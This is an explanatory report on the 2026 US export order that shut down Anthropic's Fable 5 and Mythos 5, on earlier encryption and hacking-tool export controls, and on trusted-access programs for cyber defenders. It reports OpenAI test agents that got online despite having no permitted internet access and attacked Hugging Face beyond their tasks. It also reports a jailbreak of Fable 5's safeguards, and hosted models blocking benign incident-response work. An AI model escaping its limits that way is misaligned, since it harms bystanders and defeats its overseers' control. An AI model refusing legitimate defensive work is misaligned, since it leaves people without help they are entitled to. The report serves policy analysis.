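Two days later, on a call with White House officials about something else, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned that his researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called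 senior officials that evening or the next morning.

At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic didn't, and shortly after 5 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed letter", which in this case told Anthropic that it needed a license before exporting particular products. Under the export rules, giving a foreign national access counts as an export, even if the person is in the United States and works for the exporter. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

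How long people went without the models depended on who they were (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026; Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

| Who lost access | What they lost | When it came back |
|---|---|---|
| The public, worldwide | Fable 5 | 1 July |
| More than 100 approved US companies and agencies | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
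| Other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones | Mythos 5, where Anthropic had granted it | Anthropic was still negotiating on 1 July |
| The European Union | An offer of access to Mythos, made in early June | Presumably after the controls ended |

Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models. Taken literally, this statement covers Mythos Preview, which Glasswing partners had used since April. If the partners kept access to it, they lost only the improvement from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, which had been available to them for three days.

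### The case for the order

The government didn't publish its evidence. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials described the bypass only verbally and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Most other information comes from officials who spoke to journalists, often anonymously.

One of the government's concerns was China. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had given Mythos access to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic withdrew the access quickly when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan,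 2026) relays a claim from the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model. An official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released Fable 5 anyway. Officials added that the company had failed to honor a 2 June executive order on testing models before release, although Ortutay (2026) notes in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* that taking part was voluntary. Anthropic says the government had explicitly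 approved the release, and a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem.

A better argument for the order than either of these is that only Fable 5's safeguards kept Mythos 5's hacking ability from the public, since the two models are otherwise the same. An official told Axios that the government didn't see other companies' models as comparable threats because they fell short of Mythos, and that models at that level would have to go through the administration first so that national security agencies could harden their systems. On this view, a bypass matters even if it has so far produced only trivial results, because attackers might extend it or combine it with others, and officials had about a day to judge how far it went. Officials could also reverse a shutdown within weeks, but nobody can take back an exploit that criminals already have. In *The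 Once And Future Fable #2*, the blogger thezvi doubts that Anthropic was wrong this time, but expects that some company will one day insist a model is fine and be badly mistaken.

However, Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report, and this was the only part of the dispute that anyone tested. Anthropic had a great deal at stake and ran the tests itself, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

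The older models' success in the tests doesn't show how they would compare with a bypassed Fable 5 on undiscovered flaws. Anthropic described the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed as minor and previously known, so some may have been in the older models' training data. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but outsiders can't check that without Amazon's report.

### The security leaders' letter

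On Sunday, 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. The letter had just over 40 signatures that evening and nearly 150 two days later. The 126 signatories SC Media counted at one point included at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives.

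The signatories wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could all do what had alarmed the government. They thought China's government probably had private models better than the published ones. They asked for rules based on scientific evidence, made through a democratic process and no stricter than public safety requires.

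Two critics of the letter found it inconsistent. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who cofounded an AI security company, thought its statements contradicted each other and pointed out that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway.

Korman has a point. If weaker models can do everything the bypass allowed, then attackers gained almost nothing from it, but defenders could also get the same help from those models, which stayed online. The signatories can answer that they were comparing one narrow ability, and that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were better at other things. Stamos himself said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5 could write a demonstration of a flaw, but only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations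 into complete attacks without human help. By his account, the abilities that set the new models apart in security work were in Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

The signatures are good evidence of what experienced defenders expected to happen, but they can't be evidence of harm because Stamos published the letter less than two days after the models went offline.

### Did the June shutdown weaken anyone's defenses?

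Several people said that losing access harmed defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) states that the loss "stunted" the cyber capabilities of allies but gives no example. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, but did not say what for. Chatham House objects that the ban also shut out foreign AI safety institutes, which weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. That is a plausible harm to oversight, but it is a separate question from whether anyone's network became less safe.

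The shutdown was also too short to do much damage by delaying the discovery of flaws. In the studies from before today's AI tools, the chance that somebody else would find a given flaw was very roughly 6% to 22% a year. At those rates, if the shutdown delayed the discovery of 1,000 flaws by 19 days, attackers would have found between 3 and 13 of them in that time. AI has probably raised the rates, but attackers also don't exploit most of the flaws they could. If the controls had lasted a year, the same calculation would give 60 to 220 flaws.

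Published counts are too far apart in time to show a dip. For example, Anthropic's tally of flaws in open-source software is available for 22 May and 2 November, so it would not show a slow fortnight in June.

The lasting problems came from the terms on which the models returned. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make Fable 5 less useful to defenders. The stricter classifier that Anthropic trained in response does interrupt more harmless coding and debugging, so she was right about the direction of the change. After the model came back, she complained in a post about "trigger-happy guardrails" that hold defenders up, but gave no measurements.

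Access also became less predictable. When Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to selected organizations on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and to report significant jailbreaks quickly, which may prevent another 90-minute ultimatum. But a security team that relies on one such model now has to plan for losing it overnight. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), security experts worried that American companies, to avoid provoking the government, may remove abilities that defenders rely on.

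### Hugging Face's attack log

The administration spent June pressing for stronger guardrails. In July a defender ran into the guardrails that already existed.

Over a weekend in July, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved into several internal computer clusters. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents.

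The log of the agents' actions contained more than 17,000 events. The investigators needed to build a timeline, identify which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model, on the company's own machines, and it completed the analysis. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

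Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign. Hugging Face didn't name the providers, so outsiders can't tell whether an Anthropic model was among those that failed. The case still shows how a classifier can block work in a benign category. The category is defined by what the user is trying to do, but a classifier works only from text, and attack logs contain attack material. A test could easily miss this problem. In the student competition, three models from 2024 refused no log-analysis requests, perhaps because the students' logs contained much less live attack material.

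Hugging Face estimated that using AI cut the analysis from the usual days to hours. It didn't compare GLM-5.2 with the models that refused, and it didn't publish how many requests were blocked or how much time it lost before switching. The loss was probably small, since the whole analysis took hours, and Hugging Face doesn't claim that the intruder did more damage because of the delay. If its estimate is right, a company with no second model would have spent days on the same work, while it still didn't know which of its credentials the intruder had.

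### Two readings of the incident

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, points out that he runs a business built on open models and had previously opposed restrictions on them. His company was more careful in its disclosure. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, and said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

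Sacks agreed with Delangue, writing that the guardrails had impaired defense and that American models shouldn't have limits on tasks that Chinese models readily do. A month earlier, he had defended an order that punished Anthropic because its guardrails were too easy to bypass. Under the standard he set out in July, that order would have had little justification, because Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

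Others took a middle position. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. In the same report, carried by CNA, the analyst Shrenik Kothari agreed that American companies were losing customers because of the guardrails, but said the companies should control who gets which abilities rather than abandon safety. According to the report, companies hesitate to loosen their safeguards because attackers in recent breaches had tricked models by presenting their attacks as defensive work.

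### The attackers were OpenAI's agents

When Hugging Face published its account of the attack, it didn't know which model was responsible. It assumed someone had either jailbroken a commercial model or used an unrestricted open-weight one. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and had been taking part in an internal test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks.

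OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were "operating under reduced safeguards" and that an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the work. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, they found a way online and exploited a zero-day on the way to Hugging Face's systems. Their assigned tasks did not call for attacking an outside company. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the internal model and cut off its own researchers' access to it.

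The incident is limited evidence that safeguards burden only defenders, because a developer had loosened the attackers' restrictions for a test, on a model that no criminal could have obtained. It therefore doesn't show how easily criminals get around safeguards or how much they can do with open-weight models, but it does show that a strong model with its refusals reduced can harm a bystander even when no one intends it. OpenAI claims in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have recognized the activity as unsafe. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and recognizing an attack doesn't necessarily stop it. But if the claim is right, the kind of filter that hindered the investigators could also have flagged the attack.

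Blocking the investigators was still a mistake, because the attack in their log had already happened and refusing to read the log protected nobody.

### What the providers changed

After the break-in, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access program and said it was helping the company use OpenAI's models to improve its defenses. That solved the problem for one company, but the next victim will benefit only if it joins such a program before it is attacked.

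Anthropic loosened its filters for everyone. On 7 August it updated Fable 5's biology safeguards, and it reports that switches to a weaker model fell by about 85% in its testing. It loosened its cybersecurity filters on 1 September, when it released new models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his customers had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. His account is evidence that the filters lost Anthropic business, but it doesn't show that anyone's security suffered.

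It is also unclear whether defenders ended up better off than before the shutdown. If the stricter June classifier had raised interruptions to more than 2.5 times their earlier level, even users who got the full 60% reduction would still be interrupted more often than in the week Fable 5 came out. Anthropic hasn't published the June increase, so outsiders can't check. Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks after the change, still blocked most of the safe requests in the November tests on known vulnerabilities, and OpenAI tightened its own limits that month.

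Hugging Face's log would be a better test of incident response than any of these figures. The company could remove the credentials and let researchers send the same 17,000 events to each commercial model and to GLM-5.2. They could count the blocked requests and compare each model's timeline with the one the investigators established. Repeating the test whenever a provider changes its filters would show whether the next company to be attacked would have its requests blocked.

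## What did earlier controls on encryption and hacking tools do?

The export rules that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 in June 2026 also covered encryption software in the 1990s and have covered hacking tools since 2022. Enough time has passed to see some of the burdens those earlier controls imposed and who bore them.

### Export-grade encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and a longer key takes longer to break. In the 1990s the United States limited the length of keys in products that companies sold abroad, largely so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign communications.

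A browser and a secure website use one kind of key, often a type called RSA, to agree on a second, secret key that encrypts their traffic. According to DigiCert's *FREAK*, the rules capped RSA keys at 512 bits in exported products that used SSL, the protocol for secure web connections. The second key had only 40 secret bits in these products. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can try all 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys in about 18 minutes, but it would need around 10²² years for the 128-bit keys that companies could sell at home.

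The limits burdened American software companies, which had to offer a weaker product abroad, and their foreign customers. The limits did much less to hinder anyone determined to hide from American agencies, because the mathematics was public and programmers abroad could write strong encryption themselves. The government hasn't published how much intelligence the weak keys produced, so outsiders can't judge what the limits achieved.

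The Commerce Department took over the encryption export rules in 1996 and loosened them for mass-market and open-source software in 2000, according to the slides *The legacy of export-grade cryptography*. By then the weak export-grade settings were part of standards such as TLS 1.0, which succeeded SSL in 1999, and many servers kept accepting them long after anyone needed them.

In March 2015, researchers published an attack on these leftover settings called FREAK. An attacker who controls a point between the browser and the website, such as a public Wi-Fi router, changes the browser's request for a strong RSA key into a request for an export-grade one. A server that still supports the old setting sends a 512-bit key. The browser should reject it because it didn't request a key that weak, but the CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)*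 (2015) warned that some software accepted it. *Attack of the week* (2015), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, names Apple's encryption software and OpenSSL as vulnerable. If the browser accepts the key, the attacker can calculate the server's matching private key and read or alter the traffic.

Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) puts the cost of the attack at $100. Researchers used it to insert content into the National Security Agency's public website.

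Logjam, published that May, used the same trick against Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. Diffie-Hellman relies on a large prime number, which many servers share, and most of the computation needed to break a connection depends only on that prime. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues did this computation in advance for the most common 512-bit prime. They could then attack connections to 80% of the servers that still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman. Most servers no longer did, so Logjam affected about 8% of popular sites, compared with 10% for FREAK. In March 2016, DROWN, another attack that relied on old settings, affected 25%.

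In *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian blamed the export rules for weakening protocols so badly that even people who used modern encryption were harmed. The rules were not the only cause, since FREAK also depended on faulty browsers, and server operators had had 15 years to switch off the weak settings. The figures also measure exposure, not losses. Virus Bulletin thought FREAK suited intelligence agencies better than ordinary criminals because the attacker has to intercept the connection. Agencies don't publish lists of their victims, so any losses they caused would be hard to count.

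### Licenses for hacking tools

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 41 countries coordinated export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, added hacking tools to its list. The aim was to restrain companies such as Gamma International and Hacking Team, which sold spyware to governments.

The new entries defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections in order to extract or change data or take control. Members agreed to require licenses for the systems that generate, deliver or command such software, and for the technology needed to develop it, including know-how. The entry on know-how caused much of the trouble. The researcher's exploit for the invented image library would probably count as intrusion software, so her explanation of how it works might count as technology for developing it. She might then have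 needed a license to report the flaw to a volunteer who lived abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, proposed the American rule in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The draft would have required an export license for every destination except Canada, and it expressly covered penetration-testing products and unpublished research on vulnerabilities. Officials would have normally refused licenses for anything with zero-day capabilities. The bureau estimated 58 minutes of paperwork per application, but it admitted that it didn't know the rule's overall impact and asked companies to describe it.

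Almost 300 comments came in. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, expected the company to need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses, because its engineers in different countries discuss flaws by email, in bug trackers and face to face. They argued that nobody should ever need a license to report a bug to the people who can fix it. Filing 10,000 applications at 58 minutes each would take about 9,700 hours, or a year's work for five people. Google could pay for that, but waiting for an answer each time an engineer wanted to describe a flaw to a colleague abroad would be a bigger problem.

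Symantec, FireEye and other security companies complained that the definition also covered protective software that modifies other programs, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. The digital rights group EFF (2015) pointed out that Britain's version did not restrict fuzzing or vulnerability reporting, so some of the problem came from how the American version was drafted.

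The United States dropped the draft before it took effect, so these comments are predictions. There is a documented loss from Japan, where the controls were already in force. HP had been sponsoring Pwn2Own contests, in which researchers break into devices and the sponsor immediately passes the flaws to the manufacturers. Threatpost reports that HP pulled out of the November 2015 phone contest in Japan because it saw no clear way to get licenses quickly enough. The organizer, Dragos Ruiu, said HP had spent about $1 million on legal advice, which HP would not confirm. He complained that Wassenaar "stops the good guys and doesn't do diddly to the bad guys". Ruiu planned to go ahead with another sponsor, and both he and HP found Canada's version of the controls much clearer than Japan's.

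American officials went back to renegotiate the text in 2016 and 2017. Katie Moussouris, who later criticized the order against Fable 5, took part as a technical expert. In The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, she wrote that the old wording could have delayed the response to an attack like WannaCry by days or weeks. She gives no case in which it did, although she says every member except the United States had already adopted the controls.

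The December 2017 text exempts technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. It also narrows the entries on tools and excludes ordinary software updates. The American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), took effect in January 2022, eight years after the original agreement. It includes an exception that lets companies export to most destinations without a license, but keeps restrictions on many buyers in countries of concern. The exception doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. The bureau counted 980 shipments in 2020 in the categories that already existed and expected 120 of them, about 12%, to need a license under the new rule.

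The exemptions added to fix the controls don't explicitly cover penetration-testing tools or exploits, according to *Export Controls and Spyware* (2025) from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Some governments appear to use the controls to regulate the more advanced ones.

It is harder to say whether the controls hindered attackers. Criminal gangs don't apply for licenses, so the controls mainly affect companies that sell openly to governments. EU countries refused 67 applications to export surveillance tools in 2020 and 2021, according to SIPRI, but that count includes tools other than spyware and doesn't show whether the buyers found another supplier.

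Governments also applied the rules unevenly. Italy gave Hacking Team a general license in April 2015, three months after EU-wide controls began, according to Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*. The company could export under that license but had to report its destinations, which included Egypt. Italy revoked the license a year later, and the company would have to seek case-by-case approval for 46 countries, according to *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016). Hacking Team said it expected to get approvals. Privacy International (2018), which campaigns against surveillance, still considers controls necessary and effective, but it too wanted clearer wording to protect researchers. The evidence supports a modest version of that view, that controls can block particular sales when a government wants them to.

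### Publishing flaws and attack tools

American export rules don't cover published software and technology. Whether researchers should publish flaws and attack tools has therefore mostly been a matter of custom, and security specialists have argued about it for decades.

Supporters of publishing software flaws say that software makers ignore private reports, that attackers may already know of the flaw, and that owners can't protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about. Opponents answer that most attackers learn of a flaw only when someone publishes it. The usual compromise is to tell the maker first and publish after a deadline, such as Project Zero's 90 days.

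Attack tools raise the same dispute. In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for known weaknesses. Critics feared a wave of break-ins, but it didn't come, and scanners of this kind became ordinary equipment for administrators. SATAN's case doesn't show that later tools will also do less harm than expected, especially if they write exploits as well.

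Studies of disclosure partly support both sides. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made software makers nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source companies.

The effect of a software fix on attacks depends on what attackers already know. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attacks on decoy machines. When a software maker fixed a flaw that was already public, attacks fell, then slowly rose again. When the fix was the first public news of the flaw, attacks jumped, then gradually declined. This fits Rescorla's worry that attackers can learn where to look from a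 published fix.

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) found a much larger jump, with attacks growing by up to 100,000 times after a flaw was disclosed. It used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average. But it counted attacks, not successful break-ins, and only for flaws that attackers already knew about. While these flaws were secret, a small number of targeted victims were undefended for most of a year, and publication then exposed everyone who was slow to update. Disclosure deadlines reduce the harm by giving software makers time to prepare a fix and a reason to finish it.

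### What changes when the tool is a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers and users only send it requests, so the developer can withdraw it. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours of the government's letter, while nobody could have recalled SATAN after its release. The developer can also quickly undo a mistaken restriction. Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity filters for everyone on one day in September, whereas export-grade settings remained on other people's servers for 15 years after the government relaxed its rules.

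An exporter of penetration-testing software has to judge a buyer before the sale and may never learn what the buyer did with it. An AI model's developer can see each request and cut off a customer who starts attacking somebody. But this monitoring also means that a break-in victim who uses the model to investigate has to share its logs, including any stolen credentials in them, with the developer.

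Developers can also respond differently to two people who make the same request. The 2017 exemptions for disclosure and incident response made this distinction by purpose. That is possible partly because exporters decide whether their purpose qualifies and face penalties for breaking the rules. A classifier has only text as input, so an exemption for incident response would work for AI models only if someone accountable vouched for the user beforehand.

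The law on hosted software is also less settled. *Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) reports that countries disagree over who the exporter is when software stays on a server, and over whether using it without downloading it counts as an export. A hospital in France that uses an American model could be receiving an export under one country's interpretation of the rules but not another's.

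These advantages disappear once an exploit or a model's weights leave the developer's servers. An exploit that a hosted model has written can circulate like any other, and restricting an open-weight model after its release presents the same problem that SATAN's critics faced in 1995.

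## Can access go to defenders and not to attackers?

A filter can't distinguish an incident responder from an intruder, so someone has to vouch for the responder beforehand. Trusted access programs do this. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran a program open to individuals as well as companies. The access an approved person gets depends on the tier and the model.

### What an applicant goes through

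The researcher who found the flaw in the invented image library works for herself, so she would apply to Anthropic as an individual. According to *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page Anthropic updated this autumn, she would sign in to a verification portal, show a passport or other government photo ID, and might also have to take a live selfie. She would then describe her security work and accept the terms, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

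If Anthropic approves her, she can use its Mythos models, with looser cyber filters on those models and on Claude Opus and Sonnet. The looser filters are meant to let her respond to incidents, analyze malware, and check whether a vulnerability is real. Exploit development requires a higher tier that is open only to organizations. She could get help confirming that the crash is dangerous, but might not get help building the finished exploit that would lead the volunteers to prioritize her report.

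In return, Anthropic stores what she sends and receives to look for misuse, and by default its staff review whatever the automated checks flag. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw her access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, are off limits in every tier.

OpenAI asks individuals for an ID check, a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device for signing in. Members without the key go back to the ordinary level of access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Approved users still have to switch the program on, in some products for each request.

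OpenAI's published contract terms for companies seeking trusted access for cybersecurity let it suspend a customer "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. If somebody uses the customer's credentials in a way that breaks the terms and a third party sues, the customer pays, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply.

### The programs in force

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced that about 150 organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, would join the first 50 or so partners. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that it knew of no developer that had built safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone.

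A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with filters that had a wide safety margin, and offered Mythos 5 to partners who already had Mythos Preview. In October it opened its newer Mythos models to anyone who passes its checks, and began moving Glasswing members into the highest of three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Identity or business check; secure sign-in |
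| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Proof of testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on some general models | Identity check; a physical key for individuals |
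| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber | Stricter verification; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Blue helps less with OpenAI's strongest models. It reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. But with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, verified Blue users face the same safeguards as everyone else, according to OpenAI's help page at the end of November. This is also true of GPT-6 Astra, unless their organization also has Red approval.

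Red mainly gives users a model that refuses fewer requests. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialized model, answered only 57.3% of OpenAI's advanced test requests, and researchers who had passed the vetting complained that it still refused their requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%. Its advantage in ability is less consistent. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, but Sol did better on a harder exploit test under standard settings and on finding and writing up vulnerabilities.

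### The case for a head start

Most arguments for these programs depend on defenders getting a new model first. They use it to find and fix flaws, and the developer releases it to others once the fixes are in place. A developer can also start this work on its own. OpenAI says it used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, each of which could give an intruder higher privileges.

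Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, call such a period an adaptation buffer, a term they borrow from other researchers. They had worked on the idea at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank whose May 2025 report introduced "differential access". The report proposed promoting access to low-risk capabilities for as many defenders as possible, managing access to riskier ones, and denying the most dangerous to all but a few. It recommended that defenders keep some access even at the strictest level. It also suggested that a government or developer could run the most dangerous model itself and test other organizations' defenses as a service, so that a water company, for example, would get the results without having access to the model.

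Defenders' head start lasts until attackers get an equivalent model. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Ee and Kraprayoon estimated that open-weight models usually lag by about eight months, and AISI's later tests found a lag of 4 to 7 months.

Repairs take up part of the time before attackers catch up. Anthropic reported that patching a serious bug took two weeks on average, and Verizon reported a median of 43 days to fully fix a known exploited flaw, for a total of about 57 days. If attackers catch up after four months, a typical organization will have fixed only the flaws that defenders reported in roughly the first two months. If attackers need seven months, defenders can keep reporting for about five. Both estimates are optimistic because Verizon's median covers flaws that attackers already use, which organizations probably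 fix faster than others.

In practice, review was a bigger bottleneck than either step. By November, nearly seven months after Glasswing began, outside firms had checked only about a sixth of the suspected flaws that Anthropic's scans had found in open-source software. Organizations that patch late can become less safe during the head start, because the fixes reveal the flaws. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that the head start is wasted unless somebody helps under-resourced defenders choose, adapt and install tools. They want a government program modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

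Two theoretical papers from July 2026 examine how long a developer should hold a model back. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats the release as a game in which the developer moves first. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, a limited early-access period of 24 rounds beat both immediate release and a permanent embargo. Attack frequency was 0.27 with early access, about a fifth lower than the 0.34 under public release. When the paper varied its assumptions, some early access was best in 80% to 95% of cases. The result supports programs like Glasswing, but the paper models attackers' behavior rather than observing it.

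*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which studies open-weight releases, finds that the benefit of a head start disappears as attackers find substitutes more quickly. If the head start is the only benefit of a delay and every delay does some harm, the best delay shrinks to zero. *The Oracle's Gambit* also finds that the gain from a head start comes from the difference in ability between the new model and the old one. For a mistaken designation, both results point to a short delay or none, because defenders gain little from a head start on a model that adds little to attackers' abilities.

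*Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends tying the end of early access to milestones, such as tested patches and coverage of the open-source components that many products share. For software whose makers are working on repairs, this is more sensible than a fixed date. But some milestones will never be met, such as patches for the abandoned refrigeration controllers, and a developer could use them to keep a model restricted long after open-weight models had caught up. A milestone rule therefore also needs a date when early access ends even if the milestones haven't been met.

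Anthropic hasn't completed the sequence. It released a Mythos-class model to the public in June, less than three months after the restricted launch (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), and the model has been available since then except during the 19 days of the export order. But Anthropic withheld most of the cyber abilities from that version. It has since given more defenders access in stages, and the remaining question is which defenders still lack it.

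### Small firms, volunteers and foreign defenders

Glasswing's 12 launch partners were major technology firms, and IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* noted that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved. *The dual use gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that attackers can work through weak targets one after another, while defensive AI has to work with each organization's own mix of old devices and abandoned software. Better defensive models may therefore never reach small teams, local governments or volunteers who maintain software alone.

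In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo of the security company AISLE argues that limiting access can widen the gap between organizations with money and everyone else. AISLE sells AI tools for finding flaws, so she has a commercial interest, but the worry is reasonable because big companies have lawyers to read the terms and staff to manage the accounts.

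Developers have tried to help defenders without helping attackers by putting their models inside products that defenders already use. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is safer because a customer who can only press "scan" and receive suggested patches can't steer the model toward writing an exploit. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans can already scan their own code this way, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar program for security vendors.

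A scanner built on Mythos would help a clinic more than a Mythos account would, because the clinic has nobody to use the account. But the clinic would still need someone to install the patches, and a product with fixed functions is of little use in an unusual investigation. Anthropic's rules in December didn't yet allow partners to sell products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

Anthropic set up a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source maintainers to use Claude. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, OpenAI has a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Credits pay for more searching and for draft patches, but not for the hours that people like curl's maintainers spend deciding which reports matter, unless the organizations receiving the credits also supply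 staff.

Foreign defenders face a different obstacle. According to Anthropic's October help page, the company considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. That risk is real, but a hospital can't change its country's laws. An organization whose customers are mainly military, intelligence or police agencies also gets a more cautious review, and the US government takes part in decisions on the top tier.

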